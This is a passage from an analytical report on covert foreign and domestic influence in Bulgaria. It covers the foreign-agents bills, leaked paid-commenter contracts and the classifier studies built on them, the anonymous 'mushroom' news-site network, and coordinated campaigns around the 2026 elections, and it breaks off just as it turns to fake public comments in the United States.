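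Bulgaria bought almost all its gas from Russia at the time, so Gazprom stood to benefit from the ban. In June 2014 Anders Fogh Rasmussen, then secretary general of NATO, said allies had told him that Russia was working with environmental NGOs to keep Europe dependent on its gas. He offered no evidence for the claim, which NATO described as his personal view and Greenpeace ridiculed.

The protests and the Russian interest are facts, but the funding is an allegation. People who lived above the shale had reasons of their own to worry about groundwater. Even if Moscow had paid one of the organisers, the thousands who marched could still have sincerely opposed fracking, just as Friends of Glass had real supporters.

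The accusations against Nikolai Malinov, a former Socialist member of parliament, are more specific. He led the Russophiles, an openly pro-Russian movement. In September 2019 prosecutors charged him with spying for two Russian organisations, the Russian Institute for Strategic Studies and the Double-Headed Eagle society. They alleged that he had drafted a plan to turn Bulgaria away from the West. He denied the charge. A judge let him travel to Moscow that November, where Vladimir Putin gave him the Order of Friendship. In February 2023 the US Treasury imposed Magnitsky sanctions on him, alleging that he had bribed a judge to allow the trip.

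The medal, the charge and the sanctions are all on record. The sanctions are administrative, like Peevski's, and neither they nor the charge prove that a Russian organisation paid for the Russophiles' public statements. Readers could already tell the group's sympathies from its name. A disclosure rule could have shown them whether anyone in Moscow was giving the instructions.

The Petrohan case produced far more speculation about funding and even less evidence. In February 2026, after six people connected with a mountain lodge died, Bulgarians began to ask who backed the NGO based there, the National Protected Areas Control Agency. Deutsche Welle reported that the mother of one former pupil said she had given the group's leader large sums, but this is one person's account of private gifts. Theories about drug networks and state authorities also circulated, though no official evidence supported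 them as of 17 February. The governing parties attacked We Continue the Change – Democratic Bulgaria because the environment ministry had signed a memorandum with the NGO while the alliance was in government, but the memorandum was non-binding and is not evidence of funding.

### What the foreign agents bill would do

The bill that Vazrazhdane keeps introducing would add a second register to the existing one. The version from 11 November 2024, which ODIHR's opinion includes in English translation, would make a person or organisation a foreign agent if they receive money or other material help from abroad in connection with certain listed activities. These include informing the public, running campaigns, offering social services and "any other non-profit activity". In ODIHR's view, the list covers most of what NGOs and media do, so in practice their status would depend on whether they receive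 foreign support.

The threshold in the 2024 text was 1,000 leva, about €510. In the 2026 bill it is €1,000 in a year, and according to BCNL's *Why a Foreign Agents Registration Act is not needed*, gifts in kind and the payment of expenses count towards it. The 2024 text is carelessly drafted in places. Article 7 refers to the amount "specified in Article 6", but Article 6 contains no amount. Article 6 also excludes donations for training but then counts money for training courses.

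A recipient that passes the threshold would have 15 days to tell the Ministry of Justice who gave the money, how much, when and why. The ministry would publish this in a free online register and add the words "foreign agent" to the recipient's name in the official register of companies or NGOs. Under the 2024 text, the label would stay for five years after the last notification of foreign money, even if the recipient took only one grant. During that time, the recipient would have to display the label on its website, publications, photographs and business cards, at least half as large as the title.

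Article 11 bars foreign agents and people related to them from schools, universities, the Bulgarian Academy of Sciences and several ministries. It also forbids foreign agents to engage in politics, lobbying or electioneering, or in anything that "may influence the domestic or foreign policy of the country". ODIHR calls the reasoning circular, because the bill requires people to register for trying to influence public opinion and then prohibits them from doing so. Article 7 requires them to describe the political activities they intend to carry out, although Article 11 forbids those activities. BCNL reports that the 2026 bill keeps bans like those in Article 11.

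BCNL illustrates the 2024 bill with a hypothetical Bulgarian professor who travels to Malmö to receive an honorary degree. The Swedish university pays for his flight and hotel, he gives a lecture on television, and under the bill he would then have to leave the Academy of Sciences. This outcome depends on a broad reading of the bill, since Article 1 refers to activities on Bulgarian territory, but little in the text rules that reading out.

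Another of BCNL's examples overstates the bill's reach, at least for the version that ODIHR translated. In it, a businessman founded a charity in the 1990s and has had nothing to do with it since. Because the charity takes foreign grants, BCNL concludes that the bill would bar him from politics. As a founder, he would count as a related person and be banned from working in schools and ministries, but the ban on political activity names only foreign agents.

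The bill exempts EU funds, religious organisations, sports clubs, health care organisations and most licensed businesses. It also exempts money from "commercial transactions", which is a large gap in a law against hidden influence. An environmental group that received €2,000 from a foreign company as a donation would become a foreign agent, but a Sofia agency that the same company paid €200,000 to run a campaign could argue that it had sold a service and was therefore exempt.

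### Taking money and acting for somebody

Bulgarian National Radio's *Vazrazhdane submits bill on foreign agents* reports that Kostadin Kostadinov, the leader of Vazrazhdane, has described the bill as a copy of the American law. Congress passed that law, the Foreign Agents Registration Act, in 1938 with Nazi propaganda in mind. It differs from the bill in who must register. A person must register if they act as an agent of a foreign principal, such as a government, party or company, or act at its order or request or under its direction or control, and carry out political activities, public relations or similar work in its interest. Receiving foreign money is not enough to require registration, and someone who works without pay can still be an agent.

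The following cases come out differently under the two laws, except for the last:

| Case | Bulgarian bill, 2024 text | US Act |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign foundation gives an NGO €2,000 for a study of the courts and leaves the conclusions to the NGO. | The NGO registers, carries the label and must stay out of politics. | The grant alone does not require registration. |
| An activist spreads a foreign ministry's message on its instructions and receives nothing. | Not covered, because there is no money or other benefit. | Covered. |
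| A foreign government pays a public relations agency to run a campaign. | The agency can claim that this is a commercial transaction. | Covered. |
| A domestic bank secretly pays for a front group. | Not covered. | Not covered. |

The American definition has its own problems. It covers people who act for an intermediary financed largely by a foreign principal, and it uses the vague word "request", which a federal appeals court in 1982 placed somewhere between a command and a plea. An NGO that a foreign donor asks to take up a subject may therefore not know whether it has become an agent. Exemptions, such as those for purely academic work and for some lobbyists who register under another law, reduce the burden but also let some sponsors avoid the register.

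Registration has milder consequences in the United States than under the Bulgarian bill, though the penalties for evading it are harsher. An American agent files its contracts and payments with the Department of Justice and adds a statement naming its principal to its materials, but it may continue to lobby. A deliberate violation can bring up to five years in prison, while the fines in the Bulgarian bill range from 1,000 leva for an individual to 20,000 for an organisation that offends repeatedly.

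The Bulgarian trigger is much easier to apply because bank transfers leave a record. An official at the Ministry of Justice could list the people who received €1,000 from abroad, but would need emails, witnesses or a confession to find out which of them took orders. Editorial control, which the media law's clause covers, may be hard to prove for the same reason. But most people on the list of recipients would not be acting for anyone, and readers need to know about the sponsor's influence.

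### The argument for transparency

Vazrazhdane argues that organisations that shape public opinion should disclose who funds them. When the party introduced its foreign agents bill in 2024, it also said that media and NGOs should "act in accordance with national interests", according to BTA's *Vazrazhdane Submits Bill on Foreign Agents* (2024). This second aim has little to do with disclosure, because it requires someone in authority to decide what the national interest is, while disclosing the sponsor lets readers judge a message for themselves.

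BTA's *Vazrazhdane's Foreign Agents Registration Bill Killed on First Reading* (2025) describes the three-hour debate on that version. Kostadinov, citing the Trump administration, said American funding had totalled $431 million over four years, and accused Capital, Mediapool and two other outlets of promoting foreign influence. Kiril Petkov, of We Continue the Change – Democratic Bulgaria, replied that no such sum existed. Even if the figure was right, readers could not tell from it whether any donor told a recipient what to write.

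Tsoncho Ganev, also of Vazrazhdane, said the bill would not stop parties and media from taking American money and would only make them declare it. He was right that they could still take it, but a party that did so would become a foreign agent, and Article 11 would then forbid it to campaign in elections. Daniel Lorer, from Petkov's alliance, also exaggerated when he said that Vazrazhdane had taken an identical text from the Russian law of 2012. The bill does resemble that law but is broader in one respect. ODIHR notes that comparable laws usually apply to political activities, and the Bulgarian bill requires no such link.

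BCNL replies that the bill pursues "nobody's agents", because it does not require the authorities to prove that a recipient acts on behalf of, for the account of or in the interest of anyone else. BCNL also considers a new register unnecessary, because NGOs already report to the authorities and legal entities must declare their actual owners.

The point about agency is convincing, but the one about existing rules is weaker. A donor does not own a foundation, so a declaration of actual owners can leave out the sponsor. The public is also due to lose free access to such data on companies. While a campaign was still running, readers would learn much more from a public notice within 15 days that names the foreign source and the amount than from an annual report. The notice would also cover private-benefit associations and individuals. Vazrazhdane could have proposed it without the label or the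 bans.

ODIHR objects even to parts of the disclosure duty. It argues that human rights treaties do not allow a state to restrict freedom of association for the sake of transparency alone, though transparency can serve an aim they do allow, such as national security or preventing money laundering. A government that relies on such an aim has to identify a real danger. Vazrazhdane's explanatory note refers to "foreign ideologies" and foreign economic interests that could harm the country, but it includes no risk analysis or specific case. ODIHR also finds no explanation of why a foreign grant to an NGO is more dangerous than a foreign investment in a company.

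It expects the burden to fall mainly on groups that cannot easily raise money at home, such as those working for minorities or criticising the government. The Economic and Social Council, an official advisory body, objected on similar grounds, calling the proposals "discriminatory" and contrary to the constitution, according to Bulgarian National Radio's *The Economic and Social Council with strong reaction against Vazrazhdane-proposed bill*.

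Another, practical objection is that the bill relies on recipients to declare themselves, with fines for those who do not. An NGO that publishes the names of its American donors would be on the register within weeks, while a group that received Russian cash through a Bulgarian company would be there only if it admitted it or somebody else found the money. Bozhidar Bozhanov, another member of Petkov's alliance, came close to making this objection in the debate when he said the disturbing money was what Russia and China provided covertly.

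### Six attempts, or five

Sources disagree about how often parliament has rejected the bill. Vazrazhdane first introduced it in 2022. ODIHR reports that parliament voted that version down, but BCNL says no committee or chamber considered it, and Bulgarian National Radio also reported that it never reached a plenary debate. A version from April 2023 came to a vote in early 2024. BCNL's commentary says the vote failed for lack of a quorum, while its chapter for the European Civic Forum counts this as a rejection because all but two parliamentary groups boycotted the sitting. In September 2024, the culture and media committee rejected the next version.

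On 5 February 2025, parliament rejected the bill by 112 votes to 38, with 48 abstentions. Four Socialists joined Vazrazhdane in voting for it. The votes against came from GERB, Petkov's alliance and Peevski's party.

Vazrazhdane proposed registering "foreign agents" again in late June 2026, two months after the election. The Sofia Globe's *Petition opposes proposed laws on 'foreign agents' registration* (2026) reports that a petition against the proposal by BCNL and other NGOs had more than 5,200 signatures by 23 November. The petition also opposed a second Vazrazhdane bill, which would stop organisations from using words such as "national", "institute" and "control" in their names. Names can mislead, and the Petrohan NGO's name contained two of the listed words, but the ban is so broad that it would also force the National Youth Forum, one of the petition's organisers, to rename itself.

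The Sofia Globe warned that Radev's Progressive Bulgaria might now support Vazrazhdane's foreign agents bill. Progressive Bulgaria had recently backed another Vazrazhdane bill, on the Bulgarian language, and the paper thought this might be a reward for Vazrazhdane's help in electing Iotova president. Progressive Bulgaria has an outright majority, so it could pass the foreign agents bill alone.

Mediapool reported on 10 November that a committee had postponed its debate on the bill. The bill still reached the full chamber on 2 December, because parliamentary groups can put one of their own proposals on the agenda at the first sitting of each month. According to the newspaper Sega, none of the four responsible committees had examined it. Ivan Yanev, speaking for Progressive Bulgaria, said that he fully supported Vazrazhdane, but that such measures were feasible for large states like the United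 States, Russia and China and hard to justify in an EU member. He wanted the security services to deal with harmful foreign influence instead.

The sitting ended before a vote, so parliament has not rejected the bill and can still vote on it, as Mediapool pointed out. Sega thought the bill was unlikely to return to the chamber. Mediapool counts this as the sixth attempt, while BCNL's history lists five versions. Yanev's objection was about EU membership, not the bill's effect on Bulgarian NGOs, so the outcome may depend on how clearly EU law rules out the bill.

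### A committee on Soros and a law on lobbying

In November 2025, after several failed attempts, the previous parliament set up a temporary committee to investigate George Soros, his son Alexander and their foundations. Its mandate covered the people and NGOs they had financed in Bulgaria, and any connections with parties, magistrates, schools, media, businesses and state authorities. The European Civic Forum's report quotes the reasons given for the decision. They imply that the money served a malign influence "aiming to establish dictatorship", a conclusion reached before the committee had heard any witnesses.

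By December 2025 the committee had called only one meeting, which failed for lack of a quorum, and voters elected a new parliament the following April. The Soros foundations were an odd target for an inquiry into hidden funding, because they publish a database of many of their grants. The committee could still have asked whether they had dictated anything to the recipients, but its mandate left out every other foreign or Bulgarian sponsor.

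The Representation of Interests Transparency Act looks more promising on paper, since it regulates lobbying, which is an activity and not a source of income. The government had worked on such a law for years. NGOs protested that a draft from late 2024 would burden them disproportionately, and the justice minister who took office in 2025 agreed to drop the most controversial parts. There was still no draft for public consultation by the end of that year, but parliament passed the act at the end of March 2026, three weeks before the election.

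The Access to Information Programme (AIP), Kashumov's organisation, sharply criticises the act, which it thinks will hardly make the government's ties with private individuals more transparent. AIP's *Legislation on Access to Information* says that NGOs must enter yet another register or pay a fine, while "the actual lobbyists" remain outside the law. AIP is an NGO with a stake in the matter, and it cites no provision to support the claim about lobbyists. If the claim is right, the act has the same fault as the foreign agents bill, because it registers organisations that already publish reports and misses the people paid to speak for somebody else. Requiring consultants to name the client behind each approach to a minister would do more to expose hidden sponsors.

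### The Hungarian judgment

Yanev was right that EU law is an obstacle. On 18 June 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Hungary's 2017 law on NGO transparency. The law required organisations that received more than 7.2 million forints (about €20,000) a year from abroad to register and to describe themselves as supported from abroad on their websites and publications. They also had to report their larger foreign donors, whose details the authorities then published. The law did not ban anyone from politics, and its threshold was about twenty times that of the 2026 Bulgarian bill.

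The court still found that Hungary's law broke EU law. Hungary had restricted the free movement of capital and indirectly discriminated on grounds of nationality by treating foreign donations worse than domestic ones. The duties also infringed freedom of association and the rights to private life and data protection. ODIHR quotes the court's central objection, that the law rested on "a presumption made on principle" that foreign money and any organisation receiving it endanger a country's political and economic interests.

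The judgment leaves room for some disclosure rules. The court accepted that transparency about the funding of associations can be an overriding reason in the public interest, because some of them have considerable influence on public life and debate. Hungary wrongly applied its duties to every organisation that received more than a set sum, whether or not it had such influence. Hungary also had not shown a genuine, present and sufficiently serious threat that could justify the duties on grounds of public policy or security.

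Two weeks later, members of Bulgaria's nationalist United Patriots introduced a bill with much the same defect. FIDH's *Bulgarian draft NGO law violates EU law* (2020) explains that it would have required public-benefit NGOs to declare any foreign grant above 1,000 leva to the finance ministry within seven days, with dissolution as the ultimate penalty. EU money and domestic donations were exempt. The bill lacked the label and the political ban that Vazrazhdane later proposed, but it singled out foreign money, which the Hungarian judgment makes very hard to defend.

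The European Court of Human Rights, a separate court in Strasbourg whose judgments also bind Bulgaria, has since ruled on Russia's foreign agent laws. In *Ecodefence and Others v. Russia* (2022) it accepted, as ODIHR summarises, that transparency about NGO funding may help prevent disorder, but it referred to substantial foreign funding in sensitive areas such as elections. In *Kobaliya and Others v. Russia* (October 2024) it again found violations of freedom of expression and association, and of the right to private life. Both courts would object to a Bulgarian version with a €1,000 threshold and a ban on political activity.

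According to ODIHR, a narrower law could regulate professional, paid lobbying done under the control or direction of a foreign principal, as long as it defines such lobbying clearly and distinguishes it from the ordinary advocacy of NGOs. In a 2019 report, the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, similarly considered a duty to publish donors' identities justified only for political parties and organisations formally engaged in paid lobbying.

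Kostadinov has cited European plans as well as American law, but those plans follow the narrower model. The directive the European Commission proposed in December 2023 would cover people who represent the interests of a non-EU government. An NGO would not fall under it for receiving a grant unrelated to such work.

Such a law might not cover an astroturf campaign, because lobbying rules usually concern contacts with officials and the forty letters about the quarry appear to come from residents. To cover the letters, a legislature would have to extend the duty to anyone paid to organise public opinion for a client, and require them to name the client while the campaign is running. The courts' reasoning might allow this if the duty applies only above a substantial sum and carries no stigmatising label or ban. A legislature could also avoid the discrimination problem by treating foreign and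 domestic sponsors alike. The same rule would then apply to Russian gas money behind a protest against fracking, an American company's money behind a campaign for it, and a Bulgarian bank's money behind either.

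## Paid commenters and anonymous news sites in Bulgaria

During the protests of 2013 and 2014 against Plamen Oresharski's Socialist-led government, Bivol published leaked contracts for "reputation management". Under one, an agency would post 250 online comments a month from "virtual users with varied, typical and evolving profiles" and adjust its output to the political situation. The leak also contained 10,150 of the comments, about 2,000 from Facebook and the rest from readers' forums on news sites.

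Bivol alleged that the Socialist Party was paying for the comments with European Parliament money. Some of them praised Iliana Iotova, then a Socialist member of the European Parliament and now Bulgaria's president. Many criticised Kristalina Georgieva, then Bulgaria's European Commissioner. OCCRP, a network of investigative reporters, wrote that the leak linked Iotova to a public relations company, Leadway Media Solutions, but the Armenian site Hetq pointed out that the published documents do not prove she paid it. Bivol's follow-up article, *In 2014, the EP is launching internet trolls with “talking points”*, treats the party's paid commenters as a known fact. The leak is good evidence about the intermediary and what it produced, but the sponsor's identity is still only alleged.

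### Fifteen exposed accounts

Researchers can rarely be sure which forum comments are paid for. Todor Mihaylov, Preslav Nakov and colleagues used the leak in two studies of the forum of Dnevnik, a daily whose readers must sign in to comment. They downloaded 1,930,818 comments that 14,598 users posted between January 2013 and April 2015.

In *Exposing Paid Opinion Manipulation Trolls* (2021, first published in 2015), Mihaylov, Koychev and colleagues tried to recognise paid users. They worked with three groups. The leaked documents exposed the first group, fifteen accounts, as paid. No such documents implicated the second group, 314 users, but at least five other readers had called each of them a troll, a word that Bulgarians mostly use for someone who manipulates opinion, sometimes for money. The third group was 964 frequent commenters whom nobody had ever called a troll.

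Fifteen paid accounts were too few to train a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into groups. The researchers instead trained it to tell the 314 accused users from 314 who had never been accused, and checked whether it could also recognise the paid accounts. Only four of the fifteen had written at least 100 comments, so the test used those four and four never-accused users.

The classifier used 338 measures, mostly of behaviour. These included the votes a user's comments received, how early in a discussion the user posted, how often the comments were replies, and the days and hours they appeared. The researchers divided these figures by the user's number of comments or days in the forum to compare new accounts with old ones.

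The classifier recognised three of the four paid accounts and wrongly flagged none of the others, so it got seven out of eight right, which the paper reports as 88% accuracy. Someone tossing a coin would do at least as well about once in 28 attempts, so the result is probably more than luck, but the accuracy figure is a very rough estimate. Using only the days of the week on which people posted also gave seven out of eight, this time by catching all four paid accounts and wrongly flagging one ordinary user. Without the readers' votes, the classifier caught none of the paid accounts. The researchers urged caution about conclusions from eight cases.

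Among the most active users in each group, the paid accounts commented on only 15% of the days since they had joined, compared with 36% for the never-accused users and 52% for the accused. On the days they commented, they wrote about twice as much as the never-accused users, mostly on weekdays and during working hours. They also tended to stay out of personal quarrels. The researchers concluded that the paid users wrote for money and the accused ones mostly from conviction. If so, many of the people whom readers called trolls were simply stubborn, and the classifier had been trained on them as examples of paid commenters.

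It also failed on most paid accounts with fewer than 40 comments, a group that included nine of the fifteen. An agency could evade it by spreading the comments over more accounts. The contract's "virtual users" were invented, so nobody outside the agency knows how many people wrote under the fifteen names.

### Leaked comments and accused comments

In *Hunting for Troll Comments in News Community Forums* (2019, first published in 2016), Mihaylov and Nakov studied individual comments. The leak included 650 comments from Dnevnik's forum. To find comments accused of trolling, they searched for replies containing "troll" or "murzilka", which many Bulgarians wrongly believe is Russian for "troll". Two people read the 1,140 comments that had drawn such replies and confirmed 578 accusations.

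For each paid or accused comment, the researchers randomly picked another from the same discussion, by a user who had posted at least 100 comments and had never been accused. Without matching by discussion, the classifier could have done well just by learning which topics the agency worked on.

The classifier was right about 81% of the time for paid comments, compared with 50% for guessing. For accused comments it was right 78% of the time with all its features, and 81% with only the time of posting and the comment's position in the discussion. The other features came from the text, such as words and parts of words, punctuation, swearing, emotional tone and nicknames for politicians. Vocabulary was more useful for recognising the paid comments. Mihaylov and Nakov suggest that paid writers use a limited vocabulary because they have to defend points chosen in advance. In one leaked comment,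 the writer dismissed the demonstrators as "the paid fans of GERB".

The two studies differ somewhat on how much timing helps identify paid commenters. The day of the week was the best single clue to a paid account in the first study. In the second, timing and position helped less with paid comments than with accused ones, and the researchers suggest that paid writers were clever enough to post when everyone else did.

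An accuracy of 81% would also be less useful in a real forum, where far fewer than half the comments are paid. The leak accounts for 650 of the 1.9 million comments the researchers downloaded. If the classifier made the same proportion of mistakes on all of them, it would catch about 530 of the 650 and wrongly flag about 360,000 others. Even if there were a hundred times as many paid comments as the leak revealed, about seven in eight of the flagged comments would be genuine.

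The classifier's errors also could not reveal a paid commenter whom no reader had suspected, because the researchers would have included that person's comments among the examples from ordinary users. All 650 paid comments came from one leak, so the classifier may have learned the talking points of one campaign rather than the habits of paid writers in general. Readers also sometimes accuse people only because they disagree with them, which is why both papers warn of a "witch hunt". All the evidence of payment came from Bivol's documents, and the classifier could at most find comments that resembled the leaked ones.

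### Thousands of sites on four domains

In early 2022 the Human and Social Studies Foundation, a research group in Sofia, noticed eight news sites publishing identical articles. About 80% of the articles came from Blitz, a popular tabloid site that critics accuse of supporting Delyan Peevski. On 22 November that year, software from the media-monitoring company Sensika detected more than 370 such sites. *Bulgaria as a Russian Propaganda Laboratory* (Iakimova, Dimitrova and colleagues, 2025), the foundation's history of the network, reports that it grew to more than 4,000 sites in 2023. About 1,000 of these were active on social media.

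Researchers call the anonymous news sites "mushroom sites" because they appear quickly in large numbers and can disappear just as fast. Most were subdomains, addresses that a domain's owner can create without registering a new domain. The Center for the Study of Democracy, a Sofia think tank, quotes the foundation's earlier finding that the first 370 sites shared four parent domains and two basic page designs (CSD, 2025).

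According to DFRLab's *Suspicious Facebook assets amplify pro-Kremlin Bulgarian ‘mushroom’ websites* (2024), the network published more than 350,000 articles in 2023. DFRLab, which is part of the Atlantic Council in Washington, traced one article about a military exercise in Poland that at least 25 sites published in March 2024. According to the headline, NATO was preparing for war with Russia and its soldiers were crossing the Vistula "and…". The headline broke off there to make people click.

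Much of the material was openly pro-Russian. Iakimova and colleagues count 249,073 pro-Russian publications by the network from 2022 to 2024, and 149,932 by all other Bulgarian online media. These figures count each time a text appeared online, presumably including a great many copies of the same articles, and do not measure how many people read them.

### Money for clicks

The sites carried advertising, so they needed visitors to make money. A platform called Share4Pay recruited ordinary people to attract them and said it had more than 10,000 members. In February 2024 a reporter for RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, joined for a day. Within minutes he had a free website, which Share4Pay's staff filled with articles. He was supposed to post links to the articles wherever he could, above all on Facebook, in return for a share of the income.

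He posted fewer than ten stories, chose harmless ones, and earned nothing. Dozens of other members had complained online that they were never paid, and one woman told him it was a scam. Another user boasted of making 100 to 200 leva a month (€51 to €102), but RFE/RL could not tell whether this was a real person or an advertisement. Iakimova and colleagues describe the members as paid trolls, but RFE/RL's experience suggests that many worked unpaid for someone else's advertising business in the hope of earning money, and did not need to hold any opinion about Ukraine.

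DFRLab also found 102 Facebook pages, groups and accounts that promoted the sites. The two largest groups, about birthday cards and grandmothers' remedies, had 241,000 and 184,000 members. At least 17 of the 28 accounts showed signs of being fake, such as stock photographs or a name that did not match the profile's address. Pages sometimes linked to the same article within one to ten minutes of each other.

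Facebook also ran advertisements for at least three of the sites between 2020 and 2023. Four of the advertisements ran without the disclaimer that Facebook requires for political advertising, and two of those later disappeared. The rest named the Facebook page being advertised as both the beneficiary and the payer, which Facebook allowed even though it did not identify who had paid.

### The trail to an advertising company

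The domain records revealed more about who was behind the sites than the advertisements did. DFRLab examined the registrations of 46 sites and found that the same registrant had sometimes created several on one day. At least ten sites were registered between 2013 and 2018 with email addresses linked to AdRain, a Bulgarian advertising platform. RFE/RL traced some of those addresses to one of the company's co-owners. The Center for the Study of Democracy found AdRain's code on many of the network's sites.

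He denied having anything to do with the sites, saying that AdRain only managed advertising and that the sites belonged to its clients. He agreed that some of them seemed to copy articles in bulk from Blitz and others, but called the idea of a "machine" fiction. His explanation would account for the advertising code, since an agency's code appears on its customers' pages, but it accounts less well for the email addresses. The addresses only show who registered certain domains years before the network began growing quickly, though, and they don't identify who decided in November 2022 to fill it with Russian reports from the front.

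Changes in the content suggest that somebody was in charge of the sites. In the first half of 2023 they presented Russia as winning every battle, but by the autumn they mostly took Ukraine's side. On 3 April 2024 all the pro-Russian material disappeared at once, and thousands of separate publishers are unlikely to have removed it on the same day. From then on, the network blocked any new article containing words like "Russia" or "Putin".

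The sites praised Peevski and attacked We Continue the Change – Democratic Bulgaria, his main opponents. A simpler explanation than a sponsor is that the network copied Blitz's politics along with its content. In February 2024, Peevski asked the authorities who was behind the sites, three days after Dimitar Vatsov, who chairs the foundation, discussed them on national radio. The State Agency for National Security opened an investigation and called Vatsov in for questioning, but it has not published any findings. Iakimova and colleagues think the network was trying, unsuccessfully, to please Peevski.

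The network stopped publishing on 20 October 2024, and almost all of its sites were gone by the end of November. Some of their addresses later led to a company that sells swimming pools, but this is little evidence of who owned them before. The foundation still does not know whether the network was directed by Russia, was a business, or both.

Iakimova and colleagues argue that Bulgaria was a testing ground for Russian propaganda, because its network of sites was larger and appeared earlier than similar ones in the United States, France and other countries. But anybody who wants cheap traffic can copy a successful method, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the same people were responsible.

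### Interviews supplied by press teams

Better-known outlets can also publish the same material at the same time. The Basel Institute on Governance's *Corruption and anticorruption narratives in Bulgarian media* (2023), based on Sensika's analysis of more than 300,000 articles from 2021 and 2022, found that online networks commonly coordinated to publish politicians' statements and "interviews" that public relations teams had sent them.

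Such an interview names the politician in the headline, but readers do not learn that the politician's own staff may have written the questions, or that several outlets ran the piece because they had all received it, not because their editors found it interesting. The Basel Institute mentions the practice only briefly in its introduction, gives no examples of outlets or politicians, and does not report that anybody paid. Sending out statements is part of a press team's ordinary job, so most of the responsibility lies with the outlet that presents a statement as an interview.

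The same report describes a cruder case, in which several sites published an identical story within a few minutes, alleging that the justice minister, Krum Zarkov, had strangled a woman's cat. Coordinated copying can make a story look well sourced even when no one has provided a source.

Sensika processed more than 44 million articles and 20 million Facebook posts and comments for the Basel Institute on Governance's update, *Corruption and anti-corruption narratives in Bulgarian media* (2024), according to the institute's *How mushroom sites and disinformation stand in the way of combating corruption* (2024). The update found Facebook users posting the same comments under different posts, even on unrelated topics. It calls them "potentially trolls", and could not have said much more without a leak like Bivol's.

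### The parliamentary election of April 2026

Such campaigns continued after the mushroom sites' main domains closed. The Balkan Free Media Initiative's *TikTokcracy Tracker* (2026) concluded in mid-March that manipulation was already under way before the parliamentary election of 19 April. A report by the Center for the Study of Democracy, summarised by BTA, again listed clusters of mushroom sites among the local outlets that translate and spread pro-Russian messages. According to bne IntelliNews' *Think-tank flags Russian meddling ahead of Bulgaria election*, the same report found that the Pravda network, a group of automated news sites with alleged links to a Russian operation, published nearly 6,000 articles a month in Bulgarian.

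DFRLab's *Coordinated Bulgarian Facebook network amplifies fabricated for-profit political content* (2026) describes a much smaller operation. Dailystandart, a site with a hidden owner, published invented warnings from Vladimir Putin to the Bulgarians and often praised Rumen Radev. Six Facebook accounts, some of them apparently fake, ran nine political groups with a combined 211,600 members, and two of the accounts regularly posted links to the site in those groups.

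DFRLab concludes that the operators wanted advertising money. The site carried a lot of advertisements, but DFRLab estimates that it earned less than two dollars in January 2026. It had about 36 visitors a day, while the advertising platform, Adskeeper, requires 3,000. The operators may have reused a code that Adskeeper had issued for a bigger site, or the traffic figures may be wrong. If neither is true, profit is a poor explanation for more than two years of publishing. A political sponsor is possible, but the site could also be a failed business that nobody bothered to close, since a site that costs almost nothing to run can stay online without a profit or a sponsor.

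In another case, the articles certainly came from RT, the Russian state broadcaster banned by the EU, which published them in April as a series called "Battle for Bulgaria". DFRLab's *Kremlin-aligned actors targeted Bulgarian vote with EU interference claims* (2026) reports that a distributor called Big News Network put the articles on hundreds of sites, many named like local newspapers, such as Arizona Herald and Kenya Star. DFRLab used a script to search for three of the articles and found each on 416 or 417 of the network's 430 sites. This does not establish that Russia paid Big News Network, which had also republished Chinese state media. Few Bulgarian voters probably read these sites, but the copies keep banned articles available in search results.

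DFRLab also analysed 1,112 messages from 1 to 19 April that accused the EU of interfering in the election or censoring debate. About half came from Bulgaria and half from abroad, and activity in both groups peaked on some of the same days. On 7 April Radev wrote on Facebook that the caretaker government wanted to steal the election with EU help. Bulgarian news sites and Telegram channels aligned with Russia reported this within hours. Radev was the leading candidate, so news sites had reason to report his post without instructions from Moscow. DFRLab accepts that Bulgarian and foreign accounts could reinforce each other without always coordinating.

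Clearly coordinated posts may not have a hidden sponsor. On 14 April many Facebook pages and Telegram channels posted the same text about a referendum on the lev, Bulgaria's currency before the euro. The civic association Doyran 2025 was openly campaigning for the referendum, and said the authorities had validated 267,484 of the signatures it had collected. Some of the channels were openly pro-Russian, but that does not mean the signatories were fake or show that anyone hid a sponsor from them.

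### The presidential election

Before the presidential campaign officially began on 25 September 2026, the fact-checking site Factcheck.bg found invented opinion polls and renamed Facebook groups. According to its post-election summary, groups and pages had changed their names to direct their audiences towards particular candidates. Such a group can start a campaign with thousands of members who joined for some other reason. Inventing a poll is an even easier way to fake public support, because it requires only a made-up percentage and no fake supporters.

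According to Factcheck.bg, some pages published flattering posts about one candidate, Radostin Vasilev, and his chances of winning. The owner could be his campaign, an admirer, or somebody building an audience to sell, so the posts are not evidence that he paid for them. Vasilev did not reach the runoff, in which Iotova beat the former caretaker prime minister Andrei Gyurov, according to The Sofia Globe's *Pro-Kremlin candidate Yotova wins Bulgarian presidential elections* (2026).

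Mediapool published an analysis of social media from 20 August to 21 October that found coordinated and artificially boosted activity on a smaller scale than before the April election. The analysis ended four days before the first round, so it does not cover the last days of the campaign or the period before the runoff.

### Copied text and private records

Investigators have found little proof of AI-written text in these networks. Iakimova and colleagues describe the mushroom sites' clumsy translations of Russian war reports as "probably AI generated", which is a guess based on their quality. At Dailystandart, DFRLab found articles published at exact ten-minute intervals and the same text posted up to thirteen times. This is good evidence of automatic publishing, but a program can publish text that a person wrote or copied. DFRLab did identify AI-generated pictures of an angry Putin on Dailystandart,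 and others in RT's coverage of the election. An AI label would have applied to those pictures, but not to an article that thousands of sites copied from Blitz.

These networks didn't need a language model to get text at almost no cost, because they could copy it from others. The copying also exposed them. Even if they used AI to reword each article, the shared domains and advertising codes would still connect the sites.

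Investigators in Sofia and Washington could connect so many sites and accounts because those traces are public, or at least open to a researcher with the right software, but payment records are private. Leadway knows who paid for its comments, Share4Pay should know whose money it promised its members, and Adskeeper has to send Dailystandart's earnings, however small, to someone. The 2018 media law exempts social networks, where most of the links circulated, and nobody can enforce its duties against an unknown site owner. The State Agency for National Security was in a better position than any researcher to ask for the mushroom sites' payment records, but whether it did so is not public.

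## Public comments for hire in the United States, 2017 and 2025

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecommunications regulator, planned to repeal its net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. It received more than 22 million public comments. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, investigated where they came from and, unlike the researchers who studied Bulgaria's mushroom sites, obtained internal documents from the organisers. In May 2021 she reported that about 18 million of the comments were fake.

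American agencies must consider public comments when they write regulations. But federal law does not require them to check commenters' identities, as noted in an article from the publisher O'Reilly.

### Forty-nine cents a comment

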